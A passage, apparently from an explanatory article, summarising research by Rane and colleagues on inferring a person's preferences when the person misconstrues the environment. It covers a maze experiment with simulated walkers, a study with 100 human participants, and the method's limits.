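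Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much worse a policy can perform if the learner ignores construals. The limit is proportional to the largest reward and to the difference between the true and construed surroundings, and it grows rapidly as future rewards count for more. It can be too loose to be informative. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and each step's reward counts 90% as much as the one before, the limit for someone who mistakes an open path for a wall is 180, but the performance of any two policies can differ by at most 20.

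### Mazes and 100 participants

A test of the idea used three simulated mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blue blocks stood for buildings, and lighter squares within them, called notches, stood for unlocked buildings. Some simulated walkers used the notches as shortcuts, while others treated each block as solid. Combining these two ways of seeing the maze with a preference for either goal gave four scenarios.

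When the walker understood notches, the joint method did as well as one that inferred only rewards. In the difficult scenario, the walker preferred the pink goal but did not understand notches, and so reached it in only one of the three mazes. The joint method correctly inferred this preference, while the reward-only method inferred with confidence that the walker preferred yellow.

Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked them whether each walker had realised that notches were passable, and which goal the walker preferred. In the difficult scenario, 70% identified the preference correctly, significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing (p < 0.001). In each of the other three scenarios, 98% or 99% did.

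People's answers about rewards correlated more closely with the joint method's (0.970, p = 0.029) than with the reward-only method's (0.757, p = 0.242). Each correlation is based on only four scenarios, so the comparison is weak evidence. The instructions also told participants that walkers might not be paying attention to notches, and that a goal might then seem inaccessible. The study therefore shows that most people can take someone else's construal into account when told what that person might have overlooked, but not that they would think of it unprompted.

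The joint method had a similar advantage, because the researchers had programmed in the one distinction that walkers might miss. The researchers acknowledge that real situations have countless such features and that a simple hard-coded model would not be enough. With more possible construals, more combinations of beliefs and values would explain the same behaviour. For example, someone who doesn't apply for financial support may not want it, or may not know that she is eligible. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a learner can't work out both how a person chooses and what she values without further assumptions.

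Alice's case is also relatively easy because she already prefers either the bakery or the restaurant, and lacks only a distinction that affects how to get there. People who never had to separate heartbeat from brain function may have had no preference for a learner to infer.
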